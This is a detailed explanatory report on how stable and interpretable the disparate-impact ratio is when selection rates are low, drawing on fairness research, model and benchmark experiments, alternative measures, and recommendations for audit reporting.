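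Showing that two groups have similar rates takes even more data than detecting a large difference. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers of medical AI should conclude that a model is fair only if a 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 0.80 and 1.25. The paper applies this test to sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the model correctly identifies. If the model is equally sensitive for both groups, developers need about 600 people for an 80% chance of passing the test when half of those people have the disease, and about 30,700 when 1% do.

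Their calculation uses the variance of the log ratio, so it also applies to selection rates. If two equally large groups both have a true selection rate of 1%, each group needs about 34,000 applicants, or 340 expected selections, for an 80% chance of meeting Watson and colleagues' standard.

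## What have experiments found when models, data or scores change slightly?

Retraining a model, redrawing its data or repeating a query changes some people's scores. Experiments on trained models can show how large these changes are, but most researchers have measured them using differences between groups rather than ratios. When they do report a ratio, it is often hard to tell whether low selection rates or small groups made it unstable.

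### Retraining with a different seed

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* reports R for models trained with five different seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, such as the order in which a model sees its training examples. The researchers trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, on 9,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involved. "Selecting" a judgment therefore means predicting that it involves a given article. For each seed, they trained an ordinary version and one with a penalty designed to weaken stereotypes.

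The table gives the average R over the seven articles with enough positive cases, plus or minus the standard deviation across seeds.

| Axis | Judgments in each group | R, ordinary version | R, version with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 931 and 69 | 2.44 ± 0.35 | 3.56 ± 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 136 and 864 | 1.54 ± 0.10 | 1.48 ± 0.08 |

The gender axis compares a larger group of judgments, which contain at least one of 40 gendered words such as "she" or "husband", with a smaller group that contain none. It doesn't compare women with men.

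On that axis, the standard deviation of R was 14% of its average for the ordinary version and 21% for the version with the penalty. The average rate difference was steadier, at 14.9 ± 1.0 and 15.6 ± 0.6 percentage points respectively. The researchers attributed the unstable ratio to the group of 69 and drew no conclusion from the ratio. They tested all the models on the same 1,000 judgments, so none of this spread comes from new test data.

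The 0.73 probably overstates the effect of the seed, because the researchers also chose the penalty strength separately for each seed, from values between 0.01 and 0.5. The ordinary version's 0.35 is a better guide, although it includes the effect of resetting the thresholds after each training run. Neither spread is large enough to cast doubt on the four-fifths verdict. An R of 3.56 corresponds to a D of 0.28, and an R one standard deviation lower corresponds to a D of 0.35, still well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

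When selection rates are high and groups are large, changing the seed can make no difference to D. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tests a method for reducing bias in an early warning system, using data on 42,138 people and 20 seeds. The system gave a positive prediction to 75.6% of domestic and 95.6% of international cases with every seed, so D was always 0.79. Raising the domestic rate and lowering the international rate by half a percentage point each would have brought D up to 0.8. This is a mild test, however, because the seed affected only the solver for a logistic regression, a simple model that usually reaches nearly the same answer from different starting points.

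Seeds matter more for neural networks, at least for differences in error rates. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six seeds for a speech recognition model. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, results varied 2.7 times as widely across seeds as the bootstrap interval from a single run suggests. The seed also had a larger effect than the degree of compression in 23 of 30 comparisons. An auditor who resamples the test data for one trained model would miss this source of variation. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) traces much of the variation in another error-based measure to the order of the training data. It also shows that the order can be chosen to favour a particular group with little effect on overall accuracy.

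These two papers don't measure selection rates. Mangold and colleagues, who added privacy noise to their models, did measure them, but as differences.

### Redrawing the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) ran the classic experiment with the ratio itself in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They compared methods for making classifiers fairer on five data sets, using ten random splits into two thirds training data and one third test data. The ratio varied from split to split, which surprised them, and they concluded that such methods might be more brittle than people had thought.

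A new split changes both the model and the people it is tested on. The largest data set had about 30,000 people, but the smallest, from the New Haven firefighters' case, had 118 entries, so each of its test sets contained about 39 people. In a sample that small, one decision can change D substantially, whatever the selection rate.

*FairPrep* (2019) could not directly reproduce the original experiment's results but found a similar level of variability. It also criticised the experiment for tuning the fairness methods but not the ordinary classifiers they started from. By contrast, *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) found generally low variance in fairness measures over ten random splits of the Adult census data.

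*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) isolates the effect of the training data by training each model on a small subset of a data set and testing every model on the whole population. For many data sets and types of model, the gap in selection rates varied considerably more than accuracy did. Retraining therefore changes the true selection rates as well as an auditor's estimates of them. The paper presents this as an opportunity, since a developer can retrain several times and keep the least discriminatory model.

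In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which selection was rare. They drew 50 random samples of online biographies at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000, and trained a model on each sample to predict people's occupations. Every sample had the same proportions of women and men in each occupation.

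In the samples of 10,000 and 20,000, gender gaps sometimes changed sign. Most models labelled women as physicians more often than they did men, but some did the opposite. For surgeons, the sign changed instead for the gap in the share of actual surgeons whom the model identified.

Jourdan and colleagues recommend using the difference in selection rates for small samples because it was the steadiest of their three measures. They put its variance at about 0.01, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 for the others. (These are presumably standard deviations, since a variance of 0.01 would be too large for an outcome this rare.)

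D would have been much less steady. With samples of 10,000, the models labelled 41 test biographies as surgeons, or about 1.4% of the test set if it was 30% of the sample. If the rates for two equally large groups differed by one percentage point, they would be about 0.9% and 1.9%, and D would be just under 0.5.

### Repeating a query to a language model

A language model can give different answers even when the model and the data stay the same. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent a model the same request three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, and got two different decisions.

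One benchmark uses invented job applicants, borrowers and patients. Each profile comes in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Researchers collected 7,909 decisions from four models and divided the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's for each of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. The ratio was between 0.82 and 1 in 33 combinations and 0.77 in the other.

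The exception was Anthropic's Sonnet, which advanced 50% of job applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. With 24 profiles and two calls for each version, these rates correspond to 24 and 31 of 48 decisions. One more favourable decision for the white men's names would have raised the ratio to 25/31, or 0.81. Selection was common here, so the narrow margin comes from the small number of decisions.

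There is better evidence of a difference in the scores that Sonnet gave the applicants. Morla and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the group labels within each profile and found that, in four combinations, the observed differences between group averages were unlikely under chance alone. But the highest and lowest group averages in those combinations were only 1.4 to 2.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

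They also corrected a mistake in an earlier draft, which had compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two repeated calls. Six random scores tend to spread more widely than two, by a factor of about 2.25 if they are normally distributed, and this difference accounted for nearly all the apparent bias.

For yes-or-no decisions, the error is larger when selection is rare. At a selection rate of 50%, the chance that six independent decisions are not all the same is 1.94 times the chance that two disagree. This ratio rises to 2.60 at a selection rate of 10% and, by the same formula, to 2.96 at 1%. A benchmark that makes this comparison would therefore exaggerate bias most for the models that select the smallest share of people.

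### Adding noise to the scores

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, changed the scores directly. Their scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified. Their method selects people so that both groups have the same precision (the share of selected people who are qualified) and the same share of qualified people among those rejected.

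They prove that if every score is within ε (epsilon) of the person's true chance of being qualified, the two groups' precisions differ by at most 2ε. A group's precision is the average true chance among the people selected from it. Since no individual score is off by more than ε, precision is within ε of those people's average score. The method gives both groups the same average score, so their precisions are at most 2ε apart. The number of people selected cancels out, so the guarantee holds however low the selection rate is.

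To test this, they added random noise to an artificial example with five possible scores in one group and three in the other. They tried ten values of ε from 0.01 to 0.10, repeating each 100 times. The gaps never exceeded the bound and were usually well below it, and accuracy remained close to its best possible value of 72%. On Californian census data, the average precision gap over 100 random splits was 0.5 percentage points with their method and 3.6 points without it.

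The guarantee doesn't carry over to D, because D depends on how many people are selected, while precision depends only on who they are. Suppose a classifier selects everyone with a score of at least 0.90. In each of two groups of 1,000, ten people have a correct score of 0.90 and ten have a correct score of 0.895. If an error of 0.005 raises the second group's lower scores to 0.90, the classifier selects 20 people from that group and ten from the other, and D falls from 1 to 0.5. Precision is still 0.90 in the first group and falls only to 0.8975 in the second, a difference within the limit of 2ε, which is 0.01.

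Even perfectly equal precision says little about D. If v is the precision, r is the share of qualified people among those rejected, and b is the share of qualified people in the whole group, then

selection rate = (b − r)/(v − r)

When both groups have the same v and r, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives

D = (b₁ − r)/(b₂ − r)

where b₁ is the smaller share of qualified people. In Benger and Ligett's artificial example, the shares are 46% and 49.3%, v is 0.80 and r is 0.31, so the selection rates are about 31% and 37% and D is 0.82. A stricter classifier with the same precision and an r of 0.40 would select 15% and 23%. D would then be 0.65, a clear failure, although precision is still equal.

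### Separating low rates from small groups

Few people may be selected because the group is small or because its selection rate is low. Collecting more data makes a small group larger and its selection rate easier to estimate. But if the rate is low, D can remain sensitive to small shifts in scores no matter how large the group is.

The high-rate experiments help separate the two causes. *Fairness Theatre* had large groups and a stable ratio. *AgentFairBench* had moderate rates but only 48 decisions per group, and changing one decision would have made its only failing ratio pass. The experiment by Jourdan and colleagues had low rates, but the test set size, model quality and share of people labelled as surgeons all rose together, so it can't separate the causes.

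Some researchers have varied the two factors separately, but they measured differences rather than ratios. Brzezinski and colleagues varied the share of qualified people independently of the protected group's share of the data. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how strong the evidence of a disadvantage can be for each group size and overall selection rate. If a classifier selects half of everyone, nine rejections in a group of ten are enough for a significant result. If it selects 10%, a group with no selections must have at least 35 members for the result to be significant. At 1%, a fairly treated group must have about 370 members before its chance of having no selections is similarly low.

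Ferrara and colleagues also describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the *difference* between selection rates. Under that version, a classifier that selected 20% of one group and nobody from the other would pass, as would any classifier with both rates below 20%.

The court judgments are the closest thing to a direct test, because the groups stay the same while some articles come up much more often than others. For one seed, *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* gives the rate differences for each article before and after the penalty. The differences are precise enough that the number of judgments the model selected can be worked out from them and the group sizes. The table shows the results for the ethnicity axis, which compares 136 judgments containing certain ethnic or minority terms with 864 others. More than one pair of counts fits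 article 6, and the table uses the more plausible one.

| Article | Selected before | Selected after | Rate difference, in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (fair trial) | 13 and 358 | 13 and 307 | 31.9 to 26.0 | 0.23 to 0.27 |
| 11 (assembly) | 3 and 25 | 4 and 34 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.76 to 0.75 |
| 14 (discrimination) | 5 and 22 | 3 and 6 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.69 to 0.31 |
| 9 (religion) | 7 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 4.9 to 4.2 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

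For article 6, the rate difference shrank by six percentage points and D hardly changed, while for article 14 the difference grew by only 0.4 points and D fell by more than half. The ratio should be this sensitive to small changes when rates are low, but articles 9 and 11 show that rare selection doesn't always produce a large swing. The researchers excluded all three rare articles from their main conclusions because they had too few positive cases.

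Article 11 also shows the effect of group size. The model selected 28 judgments before the penalty and 38 after it. D barely changed on the ethnicity axis. On the gender axis, the number selected from the group of 69 rose from one to two, which raised D from 0.50 to 0.75.

This evidence comes from a single seed, and the researchers reset the threshold for each article, so the scores and thresholds didn't change by the same amount throughout. None of these experiments reports D while varying only the selection rate.

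Such a test would need a model retrained with many seeds, tens of thousands of test subjects in each group, and thresholds that select 50%, 10% and 1% of them. Based on the hazard rates, the standard deviation of ln R across seeds should be about 2.2 times as large at 10% as at 50%, and 3.3 times as large at 1%. This assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that each seed shifts a group's scores by the same amount at every threshold.

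## Is this sensitivity a defect or useful information?

When rates are low, small changes in them can change the ratio a lot, and researchers disagree about whether that is a reason to use the ratio or avoid it. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio over the rate difference, while *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) advises against ratios altogether. Much of the disagreement is about error rates, and a low error rate means something different from a low selection rate.

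### The case for the ratio

Yeh and colleagues give the example of a tool for predicting reoffending that has a false positive rate of 1% for white people and 2% for Black people, so it wrongly labels Black people high-risk twice as often. They also asked the people who wrote five papers why they had chosen their measure for training models. All five papers had used the difference between groups' rates because earlier papers did.

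Their main argument for the ratio is an asymmetry. The rate difference can never exceed 1 − D, so a minimum value of D also limits the difference, but even a very small limit on the difference allows a D of 0. (Yeh and colleagues write that a limit on the ratio guarantees any equal or smaller limit on the difference. It should be any equal or larger one.)

The difference between the selection rates is a better guide to D when the rates are high. If two rates are five percentage points apart and both are between 55% and 95%, D is between 0.92 and 0.95. If both are between 1% and 10%, the same difference can give a D anywhere from 0.17 to 0.50.

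Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, defend the ratio for selection rates in particular. They study public services that can help only a few of the people who need help. Every group's selection rate is then low, so the difference between rates is small however unevenly the service treats the groups. In their data on 135,482 American breast cancer patients, the 5% with the highest predicted risk of death include 8.8% of Black patients and 4.5% of white patients. The difference is only 4.3 percentage points, but D is 0.51. They argue that a fall in D from 0.5 to 0.1 would effectively close a partly accessible service to the disadvantaged group, even if the absolute change looked modest.

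Moon and colleagues concede that the ratio becomes statistically unstable when selection is extremely rare. Its stability also depends on the number of people selected. At an overall selection rate of 5%, their breast cancer result is based on about 6,800 selected patients, but their D of 0.35 for families known to a Toronto child welfare agency is based on only about 29 selected families out of 583.

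*No-Free-Fairness* argues that a model can become more accurate for two groups while the ratio between their error rates grows. If the error rates fall from 10% and 20% to 2% and 8%, the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to six, but the second group's rate goes from twice the first's to four times. The paper calls this ratio proportional harm and notes that epidemiologists call it relative risk.

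Even so, the paper doesn't use the plain ratio at very low rates, where negligible fluctuations can change it greatly. It sets a floor, c, and divides one group's rate by the other group's rate or by c, whichever is larger. With a floor of 1%, rates of 0.1% and 0.01% give a ratio of 0.1 instead of 10. This makes sense for errors, since both groups have very few, but it would be a poor way to judge selection. An employer who hired 0.9% of one group and nobody from the other would get a ratio of 0.9, which looks close to parity.

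The paper also concludes that strict control of the ratio can require exponentially more training data, but its proof doesn't show that controlling the ratio causes this. For any amount of data, the proof constructs a task with labels so arbitrary that the expected error rate outside a chosen subgroup is at least one quarter, whether or not anyone controls the ratio.

### Training models with each measure

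To see how the two measures relate in practice, Yeh and colleagues drew the coefficients of a logistic regression at random 1.5 million times and tested the resulting models on two data sets. They compared Black and white people in COMPAS, which contains criminal records and whether each person reoffended within two years. They compared Democratic and Republican speakers in LIAR, which contains statements labelled as lies or not.

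The models' accuracy was always between about 30% and 70%, so the difference in accuracy between groups nearly determined the ratio. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and models with the same difference in these rates between groups often had very different ratios. When the researchers removed group membership and its close proxies from the inputs, the differences in error rates stayed small, but 1 − D still ranged from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference in error rates even if no one imposes it. Random coefficients mostly produce bad models, though, so this experiment shows what is possible rather than what developers are likely to build.

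The researchers then trained models to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty was either the difference or 1 − D. They used 100 values of λ (lambda) from 0.01 to 1, with 100 random seeds for each. The choice of penalty hardly mattered: on a graph of 1 − D against the difference, both sets of models fell along nearly the same line. Yeh and colleagues explain that 1 − D is just the difference divided by q, so the ratio penalty works like a difference penalty with another weight (one that grows as q falls).

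The choice between limiting the difference and limiting the ratio mattered more when they used a Seldonian algorithm, which is designed to guarantee with high confidence that a model meets a constraint. They tried six limits from 0.025 to 0.2, with 1,000 runs each. For false negative rates on COMPAS, limiting the difference produced models with widely varying ratios, while limiting the ratio produced models that stayed on a straight line, which supports their case for the ratio.

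Their result for false positive rates on COMPAS is more ambiguous. The ratio-limited models fell on two lines below the difference-limited ones, and Yeh and colleagues take this as further evidence that limiting the ratio shrinks the difference. But each model's point lies on a line from the origin with a slope of 1/q, where q is the false positive rate in the worse-off group. A lower line means a higher q, so for the same difference, the ratio-limited models had a higher false positive rate in that group. A developer can always improve a ratio of error rates by making more errors. Increasing the two groups' rates from 1% and 2% to 11% and 12% raises D from 0.50 to 0.92 and leaves the difference unchanged.

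None of these experiments measured selection rates. Yeh and colleagues also leave open which measure needs less data and which is less sensitive to noise in the training data.

### The case against the ratio

When rates are low, a large ratio can depend on a single decision. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to eight AI models and counted adverse answers, such as saying that a person looked sick. In the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers to 0.1% of questions about Asian faces and 0.9% of those about Black faces, a ratio of nine. Llama 3.2's rates were 46.2% for women and 58.0% for men, a much larger gap but a ratio of only 1.3.

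The researchers report both measures, but no confidence intervals. There were 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse answer, so 0.1% is about one answer in 1,026. One more adverse answer would have halved the ratio. Low rates don't always make the ratio this sensitive. In the hiring questions, Qwen2.5-VL gave adverse answers 0.8% of the time for women and 3.5% for men, a ratio of 4.2. Those rates correspond to about 90 and 510 adverse answers, so one more or one fewer would barely change the ratio.

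Žliobaitė objects that ratios exaggerate discrimination even in large samples. Žliobaitė simulated 10,000 people with random scores, then reassigned the groups of a chosen share of them so that the favoured group had the highest scores among them. This share served as the true amount of discrimination. When the protected group was 90% of the population and only 10% of people got the favourable outcome, the ratios indicated severe discrimination even though this share was small.

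This may not be an exaggeration. If the share is 10%, the construction gives selection rates of 19% for the favoured group and 9% for the protected group. D is 0.47, which is accurate because members of the protected group are less than half as likely to be selected. The ratio is too severe only if 10% is the right way to describe the same situation.

Žliobaitė recommends the normalised difference, which is the rate difference divided by the largest difference possible at the same overall selection rate. For two groups of equal size, when no more than half of all applicants are selected, the largest possible difference is p + q. The measure is then

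(q − p)/(q + p) = (1 − D)/(1 + D)

This depends only on D, so it has the same instability near zero. Žliobaitė also objects that R is asymmetric, running from 0 to 1 in one direction and from 1 to infinity in the other. That is a good reason to use D or ln R.

The asymmetry can affect research. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025), which estimates fairness from incomplete data, observes that small shifts in probability can change the ratio R a lot, and discards scenarios where R is above 5 because they may be infeasible. This rule drops an R of 10 but keeps an R of 0.1, which is the same disparity with the groups swapped.

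Which algorithm appears most biased also depends on whether the ratio compares error rates or success rates. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares five face recognition algorithms. On Asian faces, the first algorithm is right for 65.00% of women and 79.78% of men, and the fifth is right for 90.00% of women and 96.78% of men. The first is the least biased of the five by the ratio of error rates (1.73, against 3.11 for the fifth) but the most biased by the ratio of success rates (0.81, against 0.93 for the fifth).

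### Four alternatives at low and high rates

The table compares D with other measures for two pairs of selection rates, 1% and 2%, and 40% and 50%. It also shows how the measures change when the lower rate rises by half a percentage point. Each ratio is the smaller value divided by the larger.

| Measure | 1% and 2% | 1.5% and 2% | 40% and 50% | 40.5% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
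| Rate difference, in points | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Odds ratio | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Arcsine difference | 0.042 | 0.019 | 0.101 | 0.096 |

The rate difference changes by the same amount at every selection rate, but a limit of one percentage point would allow an employer to hire 1% of one group and nobody from the other. A stricter limit for low selection rates would catch this, but scaling the limit to the selection rate amounts to using the ratio again. The ratio of rejection rates also misses such disparities when few people are selected.

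A group's odds of selection are its selection rate divided by its rejection rate. The odds ratio solves one of the problems above, because it is the same whether one counts selections or rejections. If both groups have logistic scores with the same spread, it is also the same at every threshold. But when few people are selected, the odds are almost equal to the selection rates, so the odds ratio is as unstable as D. It is also easy to misread. If the selection rates are 40% and 50%, members of the first group are four-fifths as likely to be selected, but the odds ratio is 0.67, which readers may take to mean two-thirds as likely.

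The arcsine difference is a compromise. It replaces each rate with the arcsine of its square root, an angle in radians, and subtracts one from the other. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that chance variation is about the same size at every rate. For n applicants, the standard deviation of the transformed rate is roughly 1/(2√n), unless the expected counts are very small. Raising the lower rate by half a point moves D about 25 times as far at 1% as at 40%, but moves the arcsine difference only about four times as far. The drawback is that readers can't tell from a value of 0.042 how much worse one group's chances are.

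### Ranking bias by how hard it is to detect

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues give the arcsine difference a practical interpretation. They propose that a classifier is more biased if it takes fewer people to detect the bias. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number needed in each is

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β)/(arcsin √q − arcsin √p)]²

where z_α and z_β depend on how many false alarms and missed differences the tester will accept. Changing either multiplies every N by the same constant, so it doesn't alter the ranking.

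With a one-sided 5% test and 90% power, it takes about 2,460 people per group to detect the difference between the first classifier's selection rates of 1% and 2%, and about 420 to detect the difference between the second's rates of 40% and 50%. If a disparity that takes fewer people to detect counts as more bias, the second classifier is more biased, whereas the disparate-impact ratio ranks the first as more biased.

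The measure falls between the difference and the ratio of two error rates. If the rates stay ten points apart while dropping from 20% and 30% to 10% and 20% and then to 0% and 10%, N falls from 319 to 213 to 42, which means the bias grows. If one rate stays twice the other while they drop from 20% and 40% to 10% and 20% and then to 5% and 10%, N rises from 88 to 213 to 463, which means the bias shrinks.

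Ivrissimtzis and colleagues want a measure that is stable near zero because classifiers keep improving, and ideally both groups' error rates approach zero. The ratio then depends on which rate falls faster. Their measure, N, grows without limit regardless of which rate falls faster, which means that bias disappears. They argue that any reasonable test should behave this way, since a sample with no errors can't reveal a difference in error rates.

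This is a good argument about evidence but a weaker one about harm, because a disparity doesn't become smaller when it is harder to detect. Suppose a classifier selects 1% of one group and nobody from the other. Detecting that disparity takes about 430 people per group, so their measure ranks the classifier almost the same as one that selects 40% of one group and 50% of the other. They offer the measure only for ranking classifiers, and its value depends on the choice of test, so it has no natural equivalent of the four-fifths threshold.

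### Comparing one group with the average

Evaluators of face recognition have tried to make the ratio steadier by changing its denominator. *FRTE Demographics*, a set of results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports how often algorithms fail to match two pictures of the same person. For each algorithm, it divides the highest failure rate for any region of birth by the lowest, and also by the arithmetic and geometric means of all the regions' rates. The geometric mean of k rates is the kth root of their product.

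According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST wanted to avoid making an algorithm with almost no errors for one group and few for another look worse than one that is less accurate for both. Its leading candidate was the geometric mean. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also prefers the geometric mean to the lowest rate, because the mean pools information from all the groups.

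Dividing the highest selection rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, instead of by the lowest rate, helps only when there are many groups. If nine groups have a rate of 1% and a tenth has 0.01%, dividing by the lowest rate gives 100, while dividing by the geometric mean gives 1.6. With two groups, whose rates are p and q, the geometric mean is √(pq), so the result is 1/√D, where D is the lower rate divided by the higher. This still grows without limit as the lower rate approaches zero.

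The method also suits error rates better than selection rates. The group with an error rate of 0.01% is the best served, so reducing its influence does little harm. If these were selection rates, that group would be almost entirely excluded, and a value of 1.6 would largely hide this.

### When a low rate matters less

The same distinction between error rates and selection rates matters to the whole dispute. If a classifier's error rates are 1% and 2%, at least 98% of each group gets the right result, and it is reasonable for a measure of bias to approach zero as the errors do. But if those are selection rates for a job or a medical treatment, at least 98% of each group goes without it, and members of one group are half as likely as members of the other to get one of the few places available. Moon and colleagues therefore have the stronger case where selection is concerned.

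Neither side in a dispute can make up for a lack of data by choosing a different measure. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) points out that a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0 both mean equal selection rates, so the same test of equal rates applies to both. Suppose an employer selects 10 of 1,000 people from one group and 20 of 1,000 from the other. The disparate-impact ratio, R, is 0.50, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 1.06, which includes equality. With 1,000 and 2,000 selections from groups of 100,000, R is still 0.50, but the interval narrows to 0.46 to 0.54.

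In groups that large, a sudden fall in D is unlikely to be sampling error, even if its cause is arbitrary, such as a new random seed. If retraining lowers one group's selection rate from 2% to 1% while the other's stays at 2%, 1,000 fewer people from the first group are selected, and the fall in D from 1 to 0.5 correctly reflects that change.

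## How should an auditor report the ratio when few people are selected?

Many audits cover only a few dozen selections, so one or two people can change the result. Suppose a classifier scores 2,000 job applicants from 0 to 100 and selects everyone who scores at least 80. It selects 24 of 1,200 applicants from group A and 12 of 800 from group B. The selection rates are 2% and 1.5%, so the disparate-impact ratio D is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. One more selection from group B would raise D to 0.81, which passes.

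### Counts, direction and an interval

The report should begin with the four counts, because every later calculation needs them. Percentages this low can mislead on their own, since rounding to whole numbers turns both rates into 2% and hides the disparity. A reader who sees "2% of 800" can't tell whether the classifier selected 12 people or 19.

The auditor then has to choose a comparison group. With A as that group, R is 0.75, which shows that B has the lower rate. The auditor should use the same comparison group in every audit so that readers can see when the disadvantage moves from one group to the other.

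An auditor can also report the gap as a difference in rates, here half a percentage point, and as a shortfall in selections. The selection rate for both groups together is 36 out of 2,000, or 1.8%. At that rate, B would have had 14.4 selections, 2.4 more than it got. If someone picked 36 of the 2,000 applicants at random, B would get 12 or fewer about 26% of the time.

The auditor then reports an approximate 95% interval for R, calculated with the variance formula for ln R, which here is 0.38 to 1.49. The data are therefore compatible with B's true rate being anywhere from 62% lower than A's to 49% higher.

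The auditor can also calculate how large a sample a firmer conclusion would require. If the two selection rates stayed the same, the interval would exclude a ratio of 1 with about 5.7 times as many applicants, and would exclude 0.8 with about 113 times as many, or 227,000. The second figure is so large because the ratio, 0.75, is close to the four-fifths threshold.

### One selection more or fewer

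A simple check is to recalculate D after adding or removing one selection in each group.

| Change | Selected from A | Selected from B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 0.75 |
| One more from B | 24 | 13 | 0.81 |
| One fewer from B | 24 | 11 | 0.69 |
| One more from A | 25 | 12 | 0.72 |
| One fewer from A | 23 | 12 | 0.78 |
| One place moves from A to B | 23 | 13 | 0.85 |

The last row suits an employer with a fixed number of places, and the others suit an employer with a fixed threshold.

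The EEOC's exception for results that would reverse if one different person were selected doesn't apply here, because it would take three such changes to put B ahead. The employer would have to rely on the broader exception for small numbers.

This check is easy to explain, but passing it proves little. Suppose the classifier had selected ten people from B instead of 12. D would be 0.63, and no change of one selection or one place would raise it to 0.8. But the 95% interval for R would run from 0.30 to 1.30, which includes 1, the value at which the selection rates are equal.

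### Rescoring with retrained models

The interval covers chance differences between batches of applicants, but not differences between versions of the model. To measure those, the auditor can ask the developer to retrain the model with, say, 20 random seeds, score the same 2,000 applicants with each version, and count how often the verdict changes. The auditor should set the threshold as the employer does, either applying a cutoff of 80 to every version if the employer always uses 80, or selecting each version's top 36 applicants if the employer always fills 36 places.

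An auditor who can't rescore everyone can shift the existing scores by the amount that scores typically vary between retrained models. Suppose retraining shifts each group's scores independently, by a random amount whose standard deviation is 0.05 times the within-group standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the disparate-impact ratio D then reaches 0.8 in about 35% of retrainings. If the standard deviation of the shifts is only 0.02 times the within-group standard deviation, D reaches 0.8 in about 18%.

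The auditor must choose whether to shift a whole group's scores together or add separate noise to each person's score. In an audit of this size, separate noise moves ln R only about half as much as group-wide shifts of the same magnitude. In an audit 100 times larger, it moves ln R about a twentieth as much as group-wide shifts do, because individual errors cancel out. If retraining shifts whole groups, adding separate noise will make a large audit look much more stable than it is.

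A result such as "the verdict changed in seven of 20 versions" shows that the developer could easily have ended up with a model that passed, but it doesn't change the selection rates of the model in use. An auditor assessing the training method instead of one model should add the variances from the two sources. With group-wide shifts of 0.05, the interval for R widens to 0.35–1.62.

### A range of thresholds

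D can also depend on the exact threshold, so the auditor should plot D over the range of thresholds the employer might plausibly use. The table gives invented but typical results for the same applicants, whose median score is 50.

| Threshold | Selected from A | Selected from B | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 612 | 388 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 70 | 126 | 74 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 79 | 29 | 16 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
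| 80 | 24 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 81 | 19 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 82 | 16 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 85 | 7 | 6 | 1.29 | 0.78 |

The classifier passes at a cutoff of 79, fails at 80, passes at 81 and fails at 82. At 85 it fails because group A has the lower selection rate. These reversals are a sign that the result depends on individual applicants. A steady fall in the ratio would suggest a real gap that widens as selection gets stricter. The rows are not independent evidence, because everyone who reaches 82 is also counted in the rows for 79, 80 and 81.

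The main verdict should use the threshold the employer applied, or one the auditor chose before seeing the results. Otherwise an employer could choose to report the ratio at a threshold of 81, and a critic could choose 82. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "discrimination-hacking" for picking the data or models that give the most favourable figures.

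The same danger arises when someone can choose which period to report. In the earlier example, with true rates of 1% and 0.5% and 1,000 applicants per group, a single audit has about a 15% chance of passing, but an employer who can choose among five separate periods has about a 56% chance of finding one that passes. Critics can instead choose the worst period, and even if both true rates are 1%, at least one of the five will almost certainly fail.

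### Combining periods or jobs

Adding more periods is often the only way to get more selections, and it is reasonable if the classifier, the threshold and the kind of applicant have stayed the same. Four periods like the one above would give 96 and 48 selections and narrow the interval for R to between 0.53 and 1.06, which is still too wide to settle the question. The direction in each period is also evidence. If the true rates were equal, B would have the lower rate in all four periods only about one time in 16.

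Combining different jobs is riskier because the combined ratio depends on which jobs each group applied for, as well as on how the classifier treated each group.

| Example | Job | Selected from A | Selected from B | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity created | First | 18 of 600 | 6 of 200 | 1.00 |
| | Second | 6 of 600 | 6 of 600 | 1.00 |
| | Combined | 24 of 1,200 | 12 of 800 | 0.75 |
| Disparity hidden | First | 12 of 300 | 12 of 600 | 0.50 |
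| | Second | 9 of 900 | 1 of 200 | 0.50 |
| | Combined | 21 of 1,200 | 13 of 800 | 0.93 |

The first example has the same totals as the worked audit, but the two groups have the same selection rate within each job. The combined ratio is low only because most of group B applied for the more selective job. In the second example, B's selection rate is half of A's in both jobs, but the combined ratio passes because most of B applied for the less selective job. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

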